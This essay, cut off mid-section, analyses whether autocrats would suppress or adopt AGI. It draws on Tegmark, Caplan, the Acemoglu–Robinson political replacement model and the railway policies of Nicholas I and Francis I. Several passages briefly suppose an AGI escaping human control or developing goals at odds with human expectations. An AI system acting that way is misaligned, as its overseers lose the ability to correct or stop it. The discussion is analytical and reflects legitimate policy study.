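# Do authoritarian regimes suppress or embrace technologies that threaten their rule?

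## The claim that an autocrat without rivals would stop AI

An authoritarian regime is a government in which one person, family or party holds power and the public has no regular means of voting it out. Such governments have often had to decide what to do about regime-threatening technologies, which are inventions that rulers or observers expect to make those in power easier to remove or weaken. Examples include printing presses, which help strangers share arguments, railways, which help them gather, and guns, which help them fight back.

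Rulers deciding whether to suppress or embrace a technology face two pressures. The first is security competition, because other states could attack or coerce a country that fell behind. The second is regime stability, because rulers want to survive threats from the public and from other members of the elite. These pressures can conflict, since a telegraph line that helps an army to mobilise also helps conspirators.

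The same conflict now appears in arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. A common reply to proposals that American companies slow down is that China will build AGI if they don't. DMMF, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that people take this reply at face value, although powerful AI might pose "tremendous challenges" to China's ruling party. Some people go further and argue that a dictator who cared only about staying in power would not want AGI at all, and would build it only out of fear of foreign rivals.

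### Tegmark's argument

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told CNBC in late 2024 that China would have a reason not to build AGI "even if the U.S. didn't exist." He had explained his reasoning that October in an essay against what some in Washington call the "entente" strategy, in which democracies would race ahead in AI, keep advanced chips from their adversaries and bargain from strength.

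The argument is roughly that nobody knows how to keep control of an AGI, and that on present trends engineers will build one before anybody finds out. An AGI outside human control would strip power from whoever held it, the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as much as the US government. A state can get most of what it wants from AI, including medicines, growth and weapons, from narrower, controllable systems, which Tegmark calls tool AI. A government that understood all this would forbid AGI at home for selfish reasons, even without a treaty. Tegmark told Davies, in *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race*, that the contest to build AGI first is "just a suicide race", and that each country should set safety standards "simply for their own purposes". He grants that leaders in Washington and Beijing have not yet seen their interests this way, and blames lobbying by the industry.

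Tegmark applies this argument to both governments, and nothing in it is specific to dictators. But an autocrat plausibly has more to lose than other rulers, since deposed autocrats often lose their freedom or their lives, and faces fewer people who could overrule a ban.

The CNBC remark contains two claims. The weaker claim is that a ruler with no foreign rival would choose not to build AGI. The stronger claim is that a ruler with rivals would also choose not to build it, because even the winner of the race would lose power. Rivals mostly add reasons to build, so if the weaker claim is false, the stronger one very likely is too. But the weaker claim could be true even if Beijing is racing to build AGI.

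The modest claim is also harder to dismiss than it looks, because it doesn't assume that AGI would certainly be a disaster. A secure ruler with no rivals has no deadline, and can use tool AI while waiting for someone to solve the control problem. Since the ruler loses little by waiting, even a smallish chance of losing everything might justify a ban. "Stop" here means postponing AGI until it's safe. Tegmark likewise would forbid AGI until its makers can give quantitative guarantees of safety.

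### Orwell and Caplan on a world without rivals

The idea that rivalry keeps technology advancing, and that rulers would gladly let it stop, is much older than the dispute about AGI. In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), a forbidden book explains the politics of the three super-states that divide the world. According to this book, machines had once promised to end drudgery, but people with leisure and schooling would have realized that the ruling minority served no purpose and swept it away. The rulers could not return to farming because more advanced rivals would have dominated any country that did. Permanent stalemate removed this threat, since none of the three states can conquer the others. Their war never ends and never endangers anyone in power, so "technical progress can cease".

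Orwell's Party lets farming go back to horse-drawn ploughs, but it still tolerates the scientific method in war and police espionage. One of the two problems it wants solved is "how to discover, against his will, what another human being is thinking". The economist Bryan Caplan discusses these passages in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club, Part 6*.

Orwell's states have enemies, but none that can defeat them. Caplan thinks nuclear weapons have put North Korea in a similar position. Because nobody invades a nuclear power, he argues, the Kim family can let the country fall far behind without being overthrown from abroad. If he is right, a ruler can escape much of the pressure of security competition even when surrounded by hostile states.

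Caplan made the argument in a more testable form than a novel in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He asks why totalitarian regimes, which try to remake their subjects as well as rule them, have been short-lived. Nazi Germany ended in military defeat, while in the Soviet Union and China, milder leaders took over after Stalin and Mao died. He thinks these leaders were milder mainly because party elites could see how much richer and happier people were in freer countries, and lost faith. A regime can prevent such comparisons by closing the country, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but a closed country borrows no ideas and falls behind, until foreigners can remove its rulers at little risk to themselves.

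Without an outside world, that dilemma disappears. Caplan argues that a global totalitarian state could stagnate economically and scientifically in perfect safety. It would even have a reason to prefer stagnation, because "Avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow correctly than a rule against only those changes that weaken the regime. To follow the narrower rule, the regime would have to forecast the political effects of every invention. This argument was published long before anyone needed it to support the claim about AI, but it is probably the best general argument for that claim.

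Two pages later Caplan lists inventions that the same regime would badly want. Brain scans could expose closet sceptics inside the party, drugs could make people docile without making them useless, genetic screening could keep independent minds out of office, and life extension could let the regime avoid a succession. As he put it in Econlib's *What the Future* (2005), "Technologically, the great danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession." So Caplan's ruler without rivals freezes most research but might fund a few lines of it generously. It isn't obvious which group AGI belongs in. It is the sort of upheaval that a rule against all change is meant to prevent, but it might also be the quickest way to read minds and cure old age, and an ageing dictator has reason to hurry even with no enemies.

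Caplan's argument applies less to present-day China, which he classes as authoritarian and no longer totalitarian. He writes that ordinary authoritarian regimes often deliver reasonable prosperity, so contact with foreigners demoralises their elites only mildly and the regimes can keep up with other countries. They therefore have less to gain from stopping change in the world.

### The opposing view

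Many people who worry about AI and dictatorship expect, contrary to Tegmark, that rulers will embrace whatever strengthens their hold on power, and that AI may strengthen it more than anything before. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, collects several statements of this view. The philosopher Toby Ord expects AI to allow detailed, automated monitoring of everything that happens in public, both physically and online. Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, says lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors could shift power from the public to elites and "especially leaders". *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds cyber warfare to the list.

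What makes these more than a list of gadgets is that every dictator depends on people who might refuse. Soldiers decline to fire on a crowd, censors look away, a police chief develops ambitions. Machines that did those jobs obediently would reduce the dependence, and a ruler with no foreign enemy at all would still want that. (Ord does hedge. The internet and encrypted messages also help rebels, and he allows that the forces might stay in balance.)

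One commenter who answered DMMF asked why China's leaders would see a threat to their power in "AGI they controlled". The commenter and Tegmark disagree mostly about control, since Tegmark assumes that nobody will control AGI and the commenter assumes that the Party will. A ruler who was sure of controlling AGI would have good reason to build it, and one who was sure that nobody could control it would not. A real ruler would probably be unsure and would hear from advisers whose careers depend on the answer.

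Autocracy may make that advice worse. Caplan writes that people in totalitarian regimes are afraid to share bad news, because warning of a disaster comes close to disloyalty. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Caplan adds that such regimes are in some ways better equipped to handle the disasters they do take seriously. So Tegmark's autocrat has the power to stop AGI but might be late to hear the reasons for stopping it.

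### What the ruler is afraid of

"Losing control" can mean at least three things here, and the claim changes with the meaning.

A ruler may fear that a technology will help the public to learn, organise or fight. Caplan cites the argument that photocopiers and fax machines did this behind the Iron Curtain. A ruler may instead fear that an insider, such as a general or a minister, will use the technology to take over. Caplan thinks that sceptics within the party were the real danger to totalitarian regimes, and that better surveillance of the population would have done little about them. Both fears fit what the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call the political replacement effect, in which innovation raises the chance that someone replaces the ruler. A different kind of fear is that an AI system will act against the wishes of the people who run it, and that they will be unable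 to stop or correct it.

Chinese officials seem to have more than one of these fears. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), judges that Beijing's more immediate fear is of people using AI to tear society apart, which is closest to fear of the public. Yet according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers have also been preparing for some of the loss-of-control risks that American researchers warn about. In November 2026 the CCP's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an article warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) points out that the article did not call for slowing down, so official fear of the machine evidently need not lead straight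 to Tegmark's conclusion.

There is a lot of historical evidence about rulers who feared the public or insiders, but very little about rulers who feared a technology itself, because earlier technologies such as the printing press never turned on their users. Past cases offer at most indirect evidence about that fear, by showing how seriously rulers take warnings of a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

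### Four responses, only one of which is stopping

Rulers who dislike a technology have more choices than yes and no. Suppose the technology is two-way radio.

- The ruler can block it. Nobody may own a transmitter, and no laboratory may work on one, the army's included.
- The ruler can reserve it for the state. Soldiers and police carry radios and engineers keep improving them, but a private citizen who owns one goes to prison.
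- The ruler can filter or license it. Citizens may have radios if they register them, keep to certain frequencies and accept that someone is listening.
- The ruler can promote it, with subsidised sets in every village, perhaps because the regime expects to do most of the talking.

Only blocking a technology stops its development. Reserving and licensing are forms of selective adoption, in which the regime adopts the technology but limits who may use it or for what purpose.

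The sensible response depends on what the ruler fears. If the threat is the public, reserving a technology for the state gives most of the protection of blocking it while giving up far fewer of its benefits. Insiders are harder to guard against, because somebody has to run the reserved system and may use it against the ruler. A ruler might split command between competing agencies or give it to a relative, and might block the technology if neither looked safe. If the ruler fears the AI itself, restricting who may use it does not help, because an AGI could escape from a state laboratory even if the public were barred from using chatbots.

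Even a long record of autocrats who censored, licensed and spied would give almost no support to the claim about AGI. Evidence for it would have to come from cases where rulers gave up a useful technology altogether, for their armies and police as well as for their subjects.

### How to tell the motives apart

A small piece of bookkeeping shows why such cases are difficult to read. Let G be what a technology adds to a ruler's wealth and grip on the country, D the danger it adds at home, and R what the ruler would lose to foreign rivals by going without it. A ruler who calculates coolly will adopt the technology when

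G + R > D

People who accept the modest claim think D is larger than G for AGI, so only R could lead a ruler to build it. Their opponents think G is larger than D, so a ruler would build it even without R. Both sides predict adoption when R is large enough, so seeing a ruler adopt AGI in that case doesn't show which side is right. Unfortunately, R and D tend to be high in the same places. A ruler whose state could lose a war could usually be overthrown after a defeat, and a ruler with foreign enemies has reason to suspect that they have domestic supporters.

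The most direct way around this problem is to study rulers with few serious rivals, because R is small for them and their choices show how G compares with D. Such rulers are rare, and historians must use decrees and letters to reconstruct the threat each ruler perceived, which is the threat that matters here. North Korea is a poor modern example of a regime renouncing technology, because its rulers secured their safety with a weapons programme.

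Sudden foreign shocks also help. A lost war or an enemy fleet in the harbour raises R within months, and if a government then adopts a technology it had resisted for decades, rivalry is the most likely reason. But defeats also empty treasuries, disgrace ministers and bring new people to power, any of which can change G and D in the same year.

Researchers can also compare how one regime treats different technologies. If a government welcomes one technology and obstructs another in the same decade, while facing the same enemies, the difference must come from the technologies and not from a general dislike of novelty. But two technologies rarely matter equally in war. A ruler who buys field guns while closing newspapers may be buying the guns because of foreign armies and closing the newspapers for domestic reasons. The most informative pairs are technologies that both had military or economic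 value but only one of which looked dangerous at home.

Whichever comparison historians use, the surviving evidence is skewed toward bans on things that were already popular, because those bans left edicts, trials and petitions. If a ruler quietly blocked an invention before it left the workshop, there may be no record of it. The claim predicts this kind of early, complete blocking, so evidence that would support it may be missing.

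## Why a ruler would block a useful technology

A ruler may block a technology that would make the country richer and raise tax revenue, because innovation can also weaken the ruler's hold on power. A ruler who loses power gains little from the extra revenue. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the political replacement effect. The name recalls economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a newcomer, because a new product partly replaces profits the monopolist already has.

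Acemoglu and Robinson turned this idea into a mathematical model in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2002) and published a revised version under the same title in the *American Political Science Review* (2006). They wanted to explain why some European governments resisted industrialization in the nineteenth century, and they count legal and economic reforms as "technology" too, but their reasoning is general. The model is useful for the claim about AI because one can add or remove a foreign enemy and see whether the ruler's decision changes.

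### The ruler's choice and the citizens' choice

The model has one ruler, a mass of citizens and an endless supply of challengers. Every period runs in the same order.

1. The ruler adopts a new technology or refuses it. Adopting costs nothing.
2. Chance determines how costly it would be to replace the ruler this time.
3. The citizens see that cost and either keep the ruler or bring in a challenger.
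4. A challenger who takes over makes a fresh decision about the technology.
5. Whoever is in power collects taxes.

A challenger who has just taken over always adopts the technology, because the citizens have already chosen their ruler for the period and the upheaval from adopting it can no longer lead to the newcomer's removal. The citizens therefore know that they can get the technology by replacing a ruler who refuses it.

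Three numbers determine the outcome.

- α is the gain from innovation. If α = 1.1, adopting the technology raises output by 10%.
- μ is the ruler's entrenchment. It is the average cost of removing a ruler who has adopted the technology, as a fraction of national output. At μ = 0 the ruler has no advantage over a challenger.
- γ is how much innovation erodes that entrenchment. Removing a ruler who has refused the technology costs γμ on average, so if γ = 1.8 the ruler's advantage is 1.8 times as large without the technology as with it.

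The actual cost varies around these averages and can be negative, since a country might do better without an incompetent ruler.

A ruler has reason to block a useful technology only if γ is greater than 1. Otherwise, adopting it would make the ruler both richer and more popular. Acemoglu and Robinson offer several reasons why innovation might weaken a ruler. One is that the new wealth may go to potential rivals. For example, if factories enrich merchants rather than landowners, the merchants can spend the money on contesting power.

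A ruler may also lose track of where trouble will come from. Suppose a country has ten provinces, two of them rebellious, and the ruler has 100 battalions. While nothing changes, the ruler can put 50 in each rebellious province. After a big economic change the ruler no longer knows which two provinces are dangerous and has to put ten in each. If 50 battalions hold the chance of a successful revolt in a dangerous province to 2%, and ten hold it only to 10%, the ruler's risk of falling rises from about 4% to 19%. (These figures are invented, but the mechanism is Acemoglu and Robinson's.)

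Their other reason is that beating challengers is a kind of selection. A ruler who has beaten several is probably well suited to present conditions, but chance would determine how well that ruler suited new ones. In both this argument and the battalions example, the technology need not help rebels in any particular way, because any large change could threaten the ruler. Caplan's case for a rule against all change rests on a similar idea.

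### Why nobody can buy the ruler off

If the technology makes the country richer, there should be enough money to compensate the ruler. The citizens could promise that if he allows the railway and loses the throne as a result, they will pay him a pension worth more than he would have kept by refusing. Economists associate this reasoning with the Coase theorem, which implies that people who can bargain freely will carry out any change that increases their total wealth.

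A ruler who gives up power in return for later compensation has no way to enforce payment. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024), written for the prize shared by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, describes why neither side can make a believable offer. Reformers have no incentive to pay a former elite once it has given up power, and an elite that promises reform while keeping power has an incentive to break its promise later. As a result, the ruler stays in power and the country goes without the technology.

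Acemoglu and Robinson think a loss of power matters more to rulers than a loss of income, because a group that expects to stay in charge can let a new industry ruin its old one and then tax the new one. They cite Britain's landed aristocracy, which kept its political power and supported industrialization even though it lowered land values.

### When blocking pays

If the ruler has adopted the technology, a challenger offers the citizens no technological gain, so they replace the ruler only when the cost of doing so is below zero. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that this cost is equally likely to fall anywhere within half a unit of its average, which makes the ruler's chance of surviving the period ½ + μ. If the ruler has refused the technology, a challenger would bring it and its gain of α − 1, so the citizens replace the ruler whenever the cost is below that gain. The ruler's chance of surviving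 is then ½ + γμ − (α − 1).

Blocking a useful technology helps a ruler stay in power by preserving their existing advantage, but it also puts their rule at risk by giving citizens a reason to want someone else.

A surviving ruler who adopted collects α times as much tax. So the two options are worth

adopting: α(½ + μ)

refusing: ½ + γμ − (α − 1)

The ruler blocks when refusing is worth more. Moving everything except γμ to the other side gives γμ > αμ + 1.5(α − 1), and dividing by μ gives the blocking condition:

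γ > α + 1.5(α − 1)/μ

If a technology adds 10% to output (α = 1.1), the ruler is moderately entrenched (μ = 0.3) and erosion is fairly serious (γ = 1.8), the right-hand side is 1.6, so the ruler blocks the technology. The table shows the direct calculation for this case, then the results when only the ruler's entrenchment changes.

| Entrenchment μ | Chance of surviving after adopting | Chance of surviving after refusing | Value of adopting | Value of refusing | Decision |
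|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55% | 49% | 0.605 | 0.49 | Adopts |
| 0.3 | 80% | 94% | 0.88 | 0.94 | Blocks |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 | Adopts |

The weakest ruler adopts the technology because refusing it would be even more dangerous, since a ruler with so little advantage to protect needs to deliver growth. The strongest ruler also adopts it, having nothing to fear. Only the ruler in the middle has an advantage that is worth protecting and that innovation could destroy. With these values of α and γ, rulers block the technology when μ is between about 0.21 and 0.41.

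The blocking condition holds only while both survival chances are below 100%, so applying it to the strongest ruler would wrongly predict that this ruler blocks too. Once a ruler is completely safe when refusing the technology, further entrenchment can only make adoption safer. Such a ruler adopts if the chance of surviving adoption is at least 1/α, which is 91% for a technology that adds 10%.

Whether a ruler blocks a technology depends heavily on the size of the gain. As α approaches 1, the ruler gains almost nothing by taking the risk of adoption, so even slight erosion is enough to cause blocking. But no ruler in the basic model blocks a technology that at least doubles output. Even a ruler with no entrenchment has a 50% chance of surviving adoption, and in the model a 50% chance of twice the income is worth as much as the old income with certainty. This result is a reason to doubt how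 the model treats risk.

### Adding a foreign enemy

Acemoglu and Robinson then let another country threaten to invade. An invasion removes the ruler for good, and a richer country is more likely to escape one. They describe the danger with two numbers, φ for how severe the threat is and δ for how advanced the enemy is compared with the home country before it innovates. The chance of escaping invasion is 1/φδ for a ruler who refuses the technology and α/φδ for one who adopts it, up to a maximum of 100%. The ruler now adopts if

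α(½ + μ) × (α/φδ) ≥ (½ + γμ − (α − 1)) × (1/φδ)

with every chance again capped at 100%.

If φδ is 1.25, the ruler who blocked the technology now adopts it. Refusing leaves an 80% chance of escaping invasion, and adopting raises it to 88%. Adopting is therefore worth 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.774, while refusing is worth 0.94 × 0.80 = 0.752. People who say that only rivalry makes dictators innovate have this pattern in mind. Acemoglu and Robinson see it in Japan after American warships arrived in 1853 and in Russia after it lost the Crimean War.

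But suppose the technology is a little more corrosive, with γ = 2. Refusing would then make the ruler completely safe at home, so it is worth 1.00 × 0.80 = 0.80, compared with 0.774 for adopting. The ruler therefore blocks the technology, knowing that this makes a successful invasion more likely.

A stronger enemy would not change this ruler's mind. Once φδ is larger than α, it reduces both chances of escape in the same proportion, so their ratio stays the same. In the model, a country that is 10% richer is at most 10% more likely to escape invasion (in relative terms), which is too small a gain to persuade some rulers to allow the technology. This limit arises because the model uses output to measure military strength. A better rifle might strengthen an army far more than it raises national income, so when a technology has direct military uses, real rivals probably put more pressure on rulers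 to adopt it than the model suggests.

### Rents and schooling

The ruler described so far lives on taxes, which grow with the economy. Many rulers also have what economists call rents, income that comes with office and doesn't grow with new technology, such as dues from serfs or revenue from mines. A ruler with large rents is more likely to block a new technology, because such a ruler gains little from innovation and would lose all the rents along with power.

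A ruler who lives on taxes alone would adopt a technology with γ = 1.5 and the same α and μ as in the main example, because adopting it yields 0.88 and blocking it yields 0.85. A ruler who also collects rents, and who values next year's income at 90% of this year's, would block it if the rents exceed about four-fifths of current tax revenue.

A ruler is less likely to block a new technology when the workforce has more human capital, the economists' term for skills. Educated workers get more out of new technology, so the ruler has more tax revenue to gain relative to the rents at risk. Acemoglu and Robinson note that a ruler weighing the same gains and risks could choose not to educate people in the first place, because educated people may also be better at organizing against the government.

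In this version of the model, blocking can end. Citizens occasionally replace a ruler who blocks a technology, the new ruler adopts it, and output rises. After enough of these increases, tax revenue outweighs rents and even secure incumbents stop resisting, though Acemoglu and Robinson add that this may take a very long time.

### What this implies for an autocrat without rivals

Very secure rulers adopt useful technologies even without a foreign enemy, and so do very insecure ones, so the lack of an enemy doesn't by itself lead to a ban. On this account, autocrats without rivals might stop AI only if their security fell between these extremes and AI's threat to their position was large enough relative to the income it added.

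Outsiders can easily misjudge which rulers are in between, because they can observe only how safe a ruler is while nothing changes, which depends on γμ. The ruler's decision also depends on how safe he would be after adopting the technology, which depends on μ alone. With μ = 0.3 and γ = 2, a ruler who refuses innovation has no chance of being overthrown at home and might look secure for decades, but adopting the technology would bring a one-in-five chance of losing power. Caplan's world dictatorship may be like this. It would be safe because it had stopped change, so it would have good reason to keep stopping it. The model's finding that secure rulers adopt new technology therefore doesn't refute Caplan.

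Tegmark's argument depends on a technology that could take power by itself, which neither version of the model includes. A crude way to add one is to let p be the chance that an AI system escapes control, and to assume that the ruler's entrenchment against human challengers does not affect p. A fully entrenched ruler then gets α(1 − p) from adopting and 1 from refusing. If AGI would add 10% to output beyond what safer AI tools could add, this ruler blocks it when p is above about 9%. If AGI would double output, the ruler blocks it only when p is above 50%.

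With this change, a ruler who is completely secure against rebels and generals might still not adopt AGI. The decision depends on what the ruler believes about p and about how much AGI offers beyond the tools, and nineteenth-century history provides no evidence on either.

### Where the model is weak

The ruler in the model cares only about expected income, and losing power only reduces that income to zero. Such a ruler would accept a coin toss between doubling the treasury and losing everything. A real dictator who expects prison or execution after losing power would want much better odds, so the model probably understates how often rulers would block technologies that promise large gains.

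In another respect the model may overstate blocking, because γ is never below 1. New technology can erode the ruler's advantage or leave it unchanged, but it can add to it only by making citizens richer and more content. The model therefore leaves out technologies such as a camera network that helps the police find dissidents. In a footnote to a May 2002 draft of the paper, Acemoglu and Robinson wrote that the argument need only hold for certain changes, and that rulers will always adopt technologies that raise output without raising the risk of replacement. That is sensible, but it means the model can't be used to tell whether a particular technology, including AI, is dangerous to a ruler.

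The foreign threat is also artificial, because it arrives without warning, lasts one period and never returns. Real rulers can often watch a rival grow stronger for years, and a country that keeps refusing technology falls further behind each time. A lasting threat would probably make blocking less attractive than a one-period threat does, at least to a ruler who looks ahead.

A lost war can also affect entrenchment. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that defeat in the Crimean War increased the domestic threat to the Russian monarchy and so lowered μ. In the main example, lowering μ from 0.3 to 0.15 makes the ruler adopt (0.715 against 0.67), even if no enemy threatens again, but lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 makes a ruler who used to adopt start blocking.

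My main doubt is about μ, because it can't be measured and Acemoglu and Robinson infer it from the history they are trying to explain.

They class the landed elites of Britain and later Germany as highly entrenched, and those of Russia and Austria-Hungary as only partly so, although the tsar faced far fewer formal limits on his power than the House of Lords did. They acknowledge in the 2002 version that the revolutions of 1848 were as intense in Germany as in Austria-Hungary. Because their theory predicts that both very strong and very weak rulers will adopt new technology, almost any government that industrialized will fit one description or the other. Testing the prediction requires a measure of entrenchment fixed before looking at the outcome.

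Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge much of this. They call their historical readings "necessarily speculative" and ask for statistical tests with quantitative measures of political competition. They also want separate models for rulers who fear new economic groups, revolution, or rivals within the elite, and a theory of how elites form the coalitions that made some of them secure. Only citizens can remove a ruler in their model, and the absence of insiders is a serious gap when it is applied to autocracies.

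One direct test, *Testing the political replacement effect* (Navarra and colleagues, 2012), used data on 102 countries from 1980 to 2005. It found, as the theory implies, that economic reform neither steadily rises nor steadily falls with political competition. This supports the model's least obvious prediction. But the study measured market reform, not the adoption of technology, and reforms often take income directly from powerful people, who might resist them even if their power were safe.

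### Acemoglu's later version

Acemoglu (2025) returns to the argument with a simpler calculation in *Institutions, Technology and Prosperity*, a paper based on his Nobel lecture. He distinguishes "economic losers", who resist a technology because it would cost them money, from "political losers", who resist because they might lose power. An elite of political losers can refuse a technology and keep its present income forever, or adopt it and earn more immediately but risk losing control in the next period.

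Suppose that the elite earns 100 a year now, would earn 120 with the technology, and would earn 20 after losing power, and that adopting the technology brings a 25% chance of losing power. The elite refuses if it values next year's income at more than 80% of this year's. A more impatient elite adopts the technology. Patience therefore makes rulers more likely to refuse, because a patient ruler gives more weight to the years out of power. Patience usually has the opposite effect on investment. An old dictator with no heir might accept a technology that a ruling party planning for the next fifty years would refuse.

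This version of the model has no foreign enemies, and refusing a technology is perfectly safe, so even a weak ruler never has to innovate to survive. But Acemoglu adds an option missing from the earlier model. An elite can adopt a technology on its own terms, by keeping the new business for itself or by adding surveillance, repression and red tape. His example is Egypt, where generals have become business owners. Adopting a technology this way lowers the risk to the elite but also reduces the country's gains.

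Suppose the elite in the example above values next year's income at 90% of this year's. Refusing the technology is then worth 100 a year on average and unrestricted adoption is worth 97.5, so the elite blocks if those are its only choices. If it can also adopt selectively, earning 112 instead of 120 but cutting the risk of losing power from 25% to 10%, that option is worth about 103.7 and the elite prefers it to blocking. Outright blocking should therefore be rarer than the original model implies, and most likely when a regime cannot contain a technology's political effects by controlling who uses it.

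## Railways in Russia and Austria

Acemoglu and Robinson's main examples of blocking are Russia under Nicholas I (reigned 1825–1855) and Austria under Francis I (died 1835). Both men had personal reasons to fear revolution. Nicholas came to the throne amid the Decembrist revolt by army officers, and French revolutionaries had guillotined Francis's aunt, Marie Antoinette.

On this account, the Russian government kept out railways and factories until defeat in the Crimean War (1853–1856) changed its mind, and the Austrian government did so until the revolution of 1848 changed its own. But according to railway historians, both governments were building railways well before either event.

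### The evidence for blocking

In 1829 Franz Riepl, a professor at the Vienna Polytechnic, proposed a steam railway from Galicia, in the empire's far north-east, through Vienna to Trieste on the Adriatic. The Rothschild bank applied in 1830 to build the northern part, and Francis turned the bank down. The historian Jerome Blum, whom Acemoglu and Robinson quote, reports that Francis refused to allow a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country".

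Officials worried even more about factories, because they would create an urban proletariat, a class of wage workers crowded into towns. From the 1790s senior Austrian officials opposed large enterprises for this reason and tried to keep the population on the land. Nicholas's government had a similar policy. Anyone who wanted to open a factory needed special permission from the governor-general and sometimes from the tsar, according to *Formation and development of railways in Russia in the XIX century* (Khusainov, 2018).

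Prussia's landowning elite, the Junkers, also feared that industry in the eastern provinces would spread socialism. Another historian whom Acemoglu and Robinson cite writes that Prussian officials were "notably suspicious of the railways at the outset" and were mainly interested in industries with military uses.

Count Kankrin, Russia's finance minister, complained that railways encouraged "frequent and useless travel, thus fostering the restless spirit of our age". He also supposedly warned that lord and peasant would sit side by side. Count Toll, who ran the transport department, supposedly called railways the most democratic institution anyone could have devised.

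Toll's remark may be unreliable. Khusainov takes it from Soviet histories published in 1939 and 1949, and Shashkova (2017), in *Russkiy put* ("The Russian Way"), warns that the 1949 book is so ideological that it sometimes distorts facts. When a government committee considered railways in 1835, Kankrin's objections were mostly economic. He said that Russia had too little trade to fill the trains, that locomotives would burn down the forests, and that moving an army would require huge numbers of wagons that would stand idle in peacetime. He called a line to Kazan, 700 km east of Moscow, "several centuries premature".

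One of Kankrin's economic arguments was that railways would take work from the many peasants who earned money by carting goods. Kolpakov (2021), in *Polemics of the 1830-1840s on Railway Transport Role*, reads this as a fear of unrest.

### How far behind they fell

Khusainov gives these lengths of track in kilometres. He gives no separate figure for Prussia, the largest German state, so this report uses Germany's instead.

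| Year | Britain | Germany | Austria | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1830 | 138 | – | – | – |
| 1835 | 251 | – | 255 | – |
| 1840 | 1,349 | 462 | 443 | 27 |
| 1845 | 4,081 | 2,226 | 747 | 27 |
| 1850 | 10,656 | 5,939 | 1,754 | 381 |

Russia's lag was enormous. In 1850 Britain had 28 times as much track in a far smaller country. (The Russian figure leaves out finished stretches of the St Petersburg–Moscow line, which opened the following year. Other historians include them and get between 520 and 601 km.)

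Austria did much better, perhaps better than the table suggests. *Into an Uncertain Future* (2009), a study of railways and liberalism in Brno, Vienna and Prague, cites a figure of 1,367 km for 1846, close to France's 1,459. Austria can hardly have laid 620 km in one year, so the two counts probably include different things. By either count, Austria was a middling railway country before its revolution.

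### Nicholas I's three lines

Acemoglu and Robinson write that Russia built only one railway line under Nicholas. It built at least three.

The first proposal came from Franz Anton von Gerstner, an Austrian engineer who arrived in Russia in 1834 at the invitation of the mining department. In January 1835 he proposed a network joining St Petersburg, Moscow, the Volga and a southern port. In return he wanted a twenty-year monopoly on railways throughout the empire, free state land, and permanent ownership of whatever he built.

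Gerstner also promoted railways to Nicholas, who feared revolution, as a way to move troops against unrest. He wrote that during disturbances in Ireland, the British government had moved troops from Manchester to Liverpool in two hours, on their way to Dublin. Nicholas then opened a committee meeting by listing the advantages of railways, especially for moving troops at short notice.

Khusainov thinks that Nicholas had disliked railways until then and that his ministers had opposed them largely to please him. An agent for a family of Urals industrialists recalled that the emperor showed a kind of hostility whenever railways came up. Shashkova thinks Nicholas supported them more consistently, and cites his note on the committee's papers that he was convinced "as before" that the project was useful. He doubted only that Gerstner could raise the money.

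Nicholas refused the monopoly but allowed a trial. A private company built 27 km of track from St Petersburg to the summer palace at Tsarskoye Selo and on to Pavlovsk, and opened it in 1837. The line carried 726,000 passengers in its first year but little freight, according to *History of Russian railways* (Shirres, 2015).

The second line ran from Warsaw, then part of the Russian Empire, towards Vienna. Shirres writes that Nicholas approved it for military reasons. Private investors began the work after 1839, ran out of money in 1842, and left the treasury to finish it.

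The third line, from St Petersburg to Moscow, is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that the regime blocked railways. Nicholas sent two engineers to the United States for a year to study railways, and they returned in favour of them. The Committee of Ministers still voted by a large majority that the line was neither possible nor worthwhile. Nicholas overruled them in 1842 and put his heir, Alexander, in charge of the committee that would build it. The line opened in 1851 with about 644 km of double track. By 1865 it had cost 74.5 million roubles, according to the German-language weekly Baltische Wochenschrift.

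The claim about one line can fairly be defended, since the Tsarskoye Selo railway was really for excursions and the Warsaw line was in Poland, which leaves one long railway in Russia proper. But in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory the ruler blocks the technology, and here the ruler, Nicholas, forced it on reluctant ministers. According to The Worthy House's 2025 review of Richard Haywood's *Russia Enters the Railway Age*, Haywood's thesis is that Nicholas's Russia was more open to modernization than its reputation suggests.

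Nicholas's openness had limits. In 1842 he told his ministers that he saw no need for railways elsewhere in Russia for the time being. Count Kleinmichel, who ran the transport department from that year, turned down a private line from Moscow to the Black Sea. Another company, which hoped to build a line from Kharkov to Feodosia in Crimea, offered Kleinmichel the title of chief founder, but even he could not get the line approved. Late in 1852 a group of French bankers proposed a line from Moscow to Odessa. They also failed, which Khusainov counts as another sign of the government's hostility to private enterprise.

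The government closely watched the railways it did allow. Gerstner could hire foreign engineers only if the chief of the gendarmes, the political police, approved each one. He could not hire Frenchmen at all, because Nicholas had not forgiven France for its revolution of 1830. When Gerstner left Russia, the same police chief took over the Tsarskoye Selo railway. The state paid for the Moscow line because, according to the decree, such an important route should remain permanently in the government's hands.

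Nicholas adopted railways selectively. He wanted a few that he controlled, and was much less willing to let merchants and foreigners build a network.

### Austria after Francis

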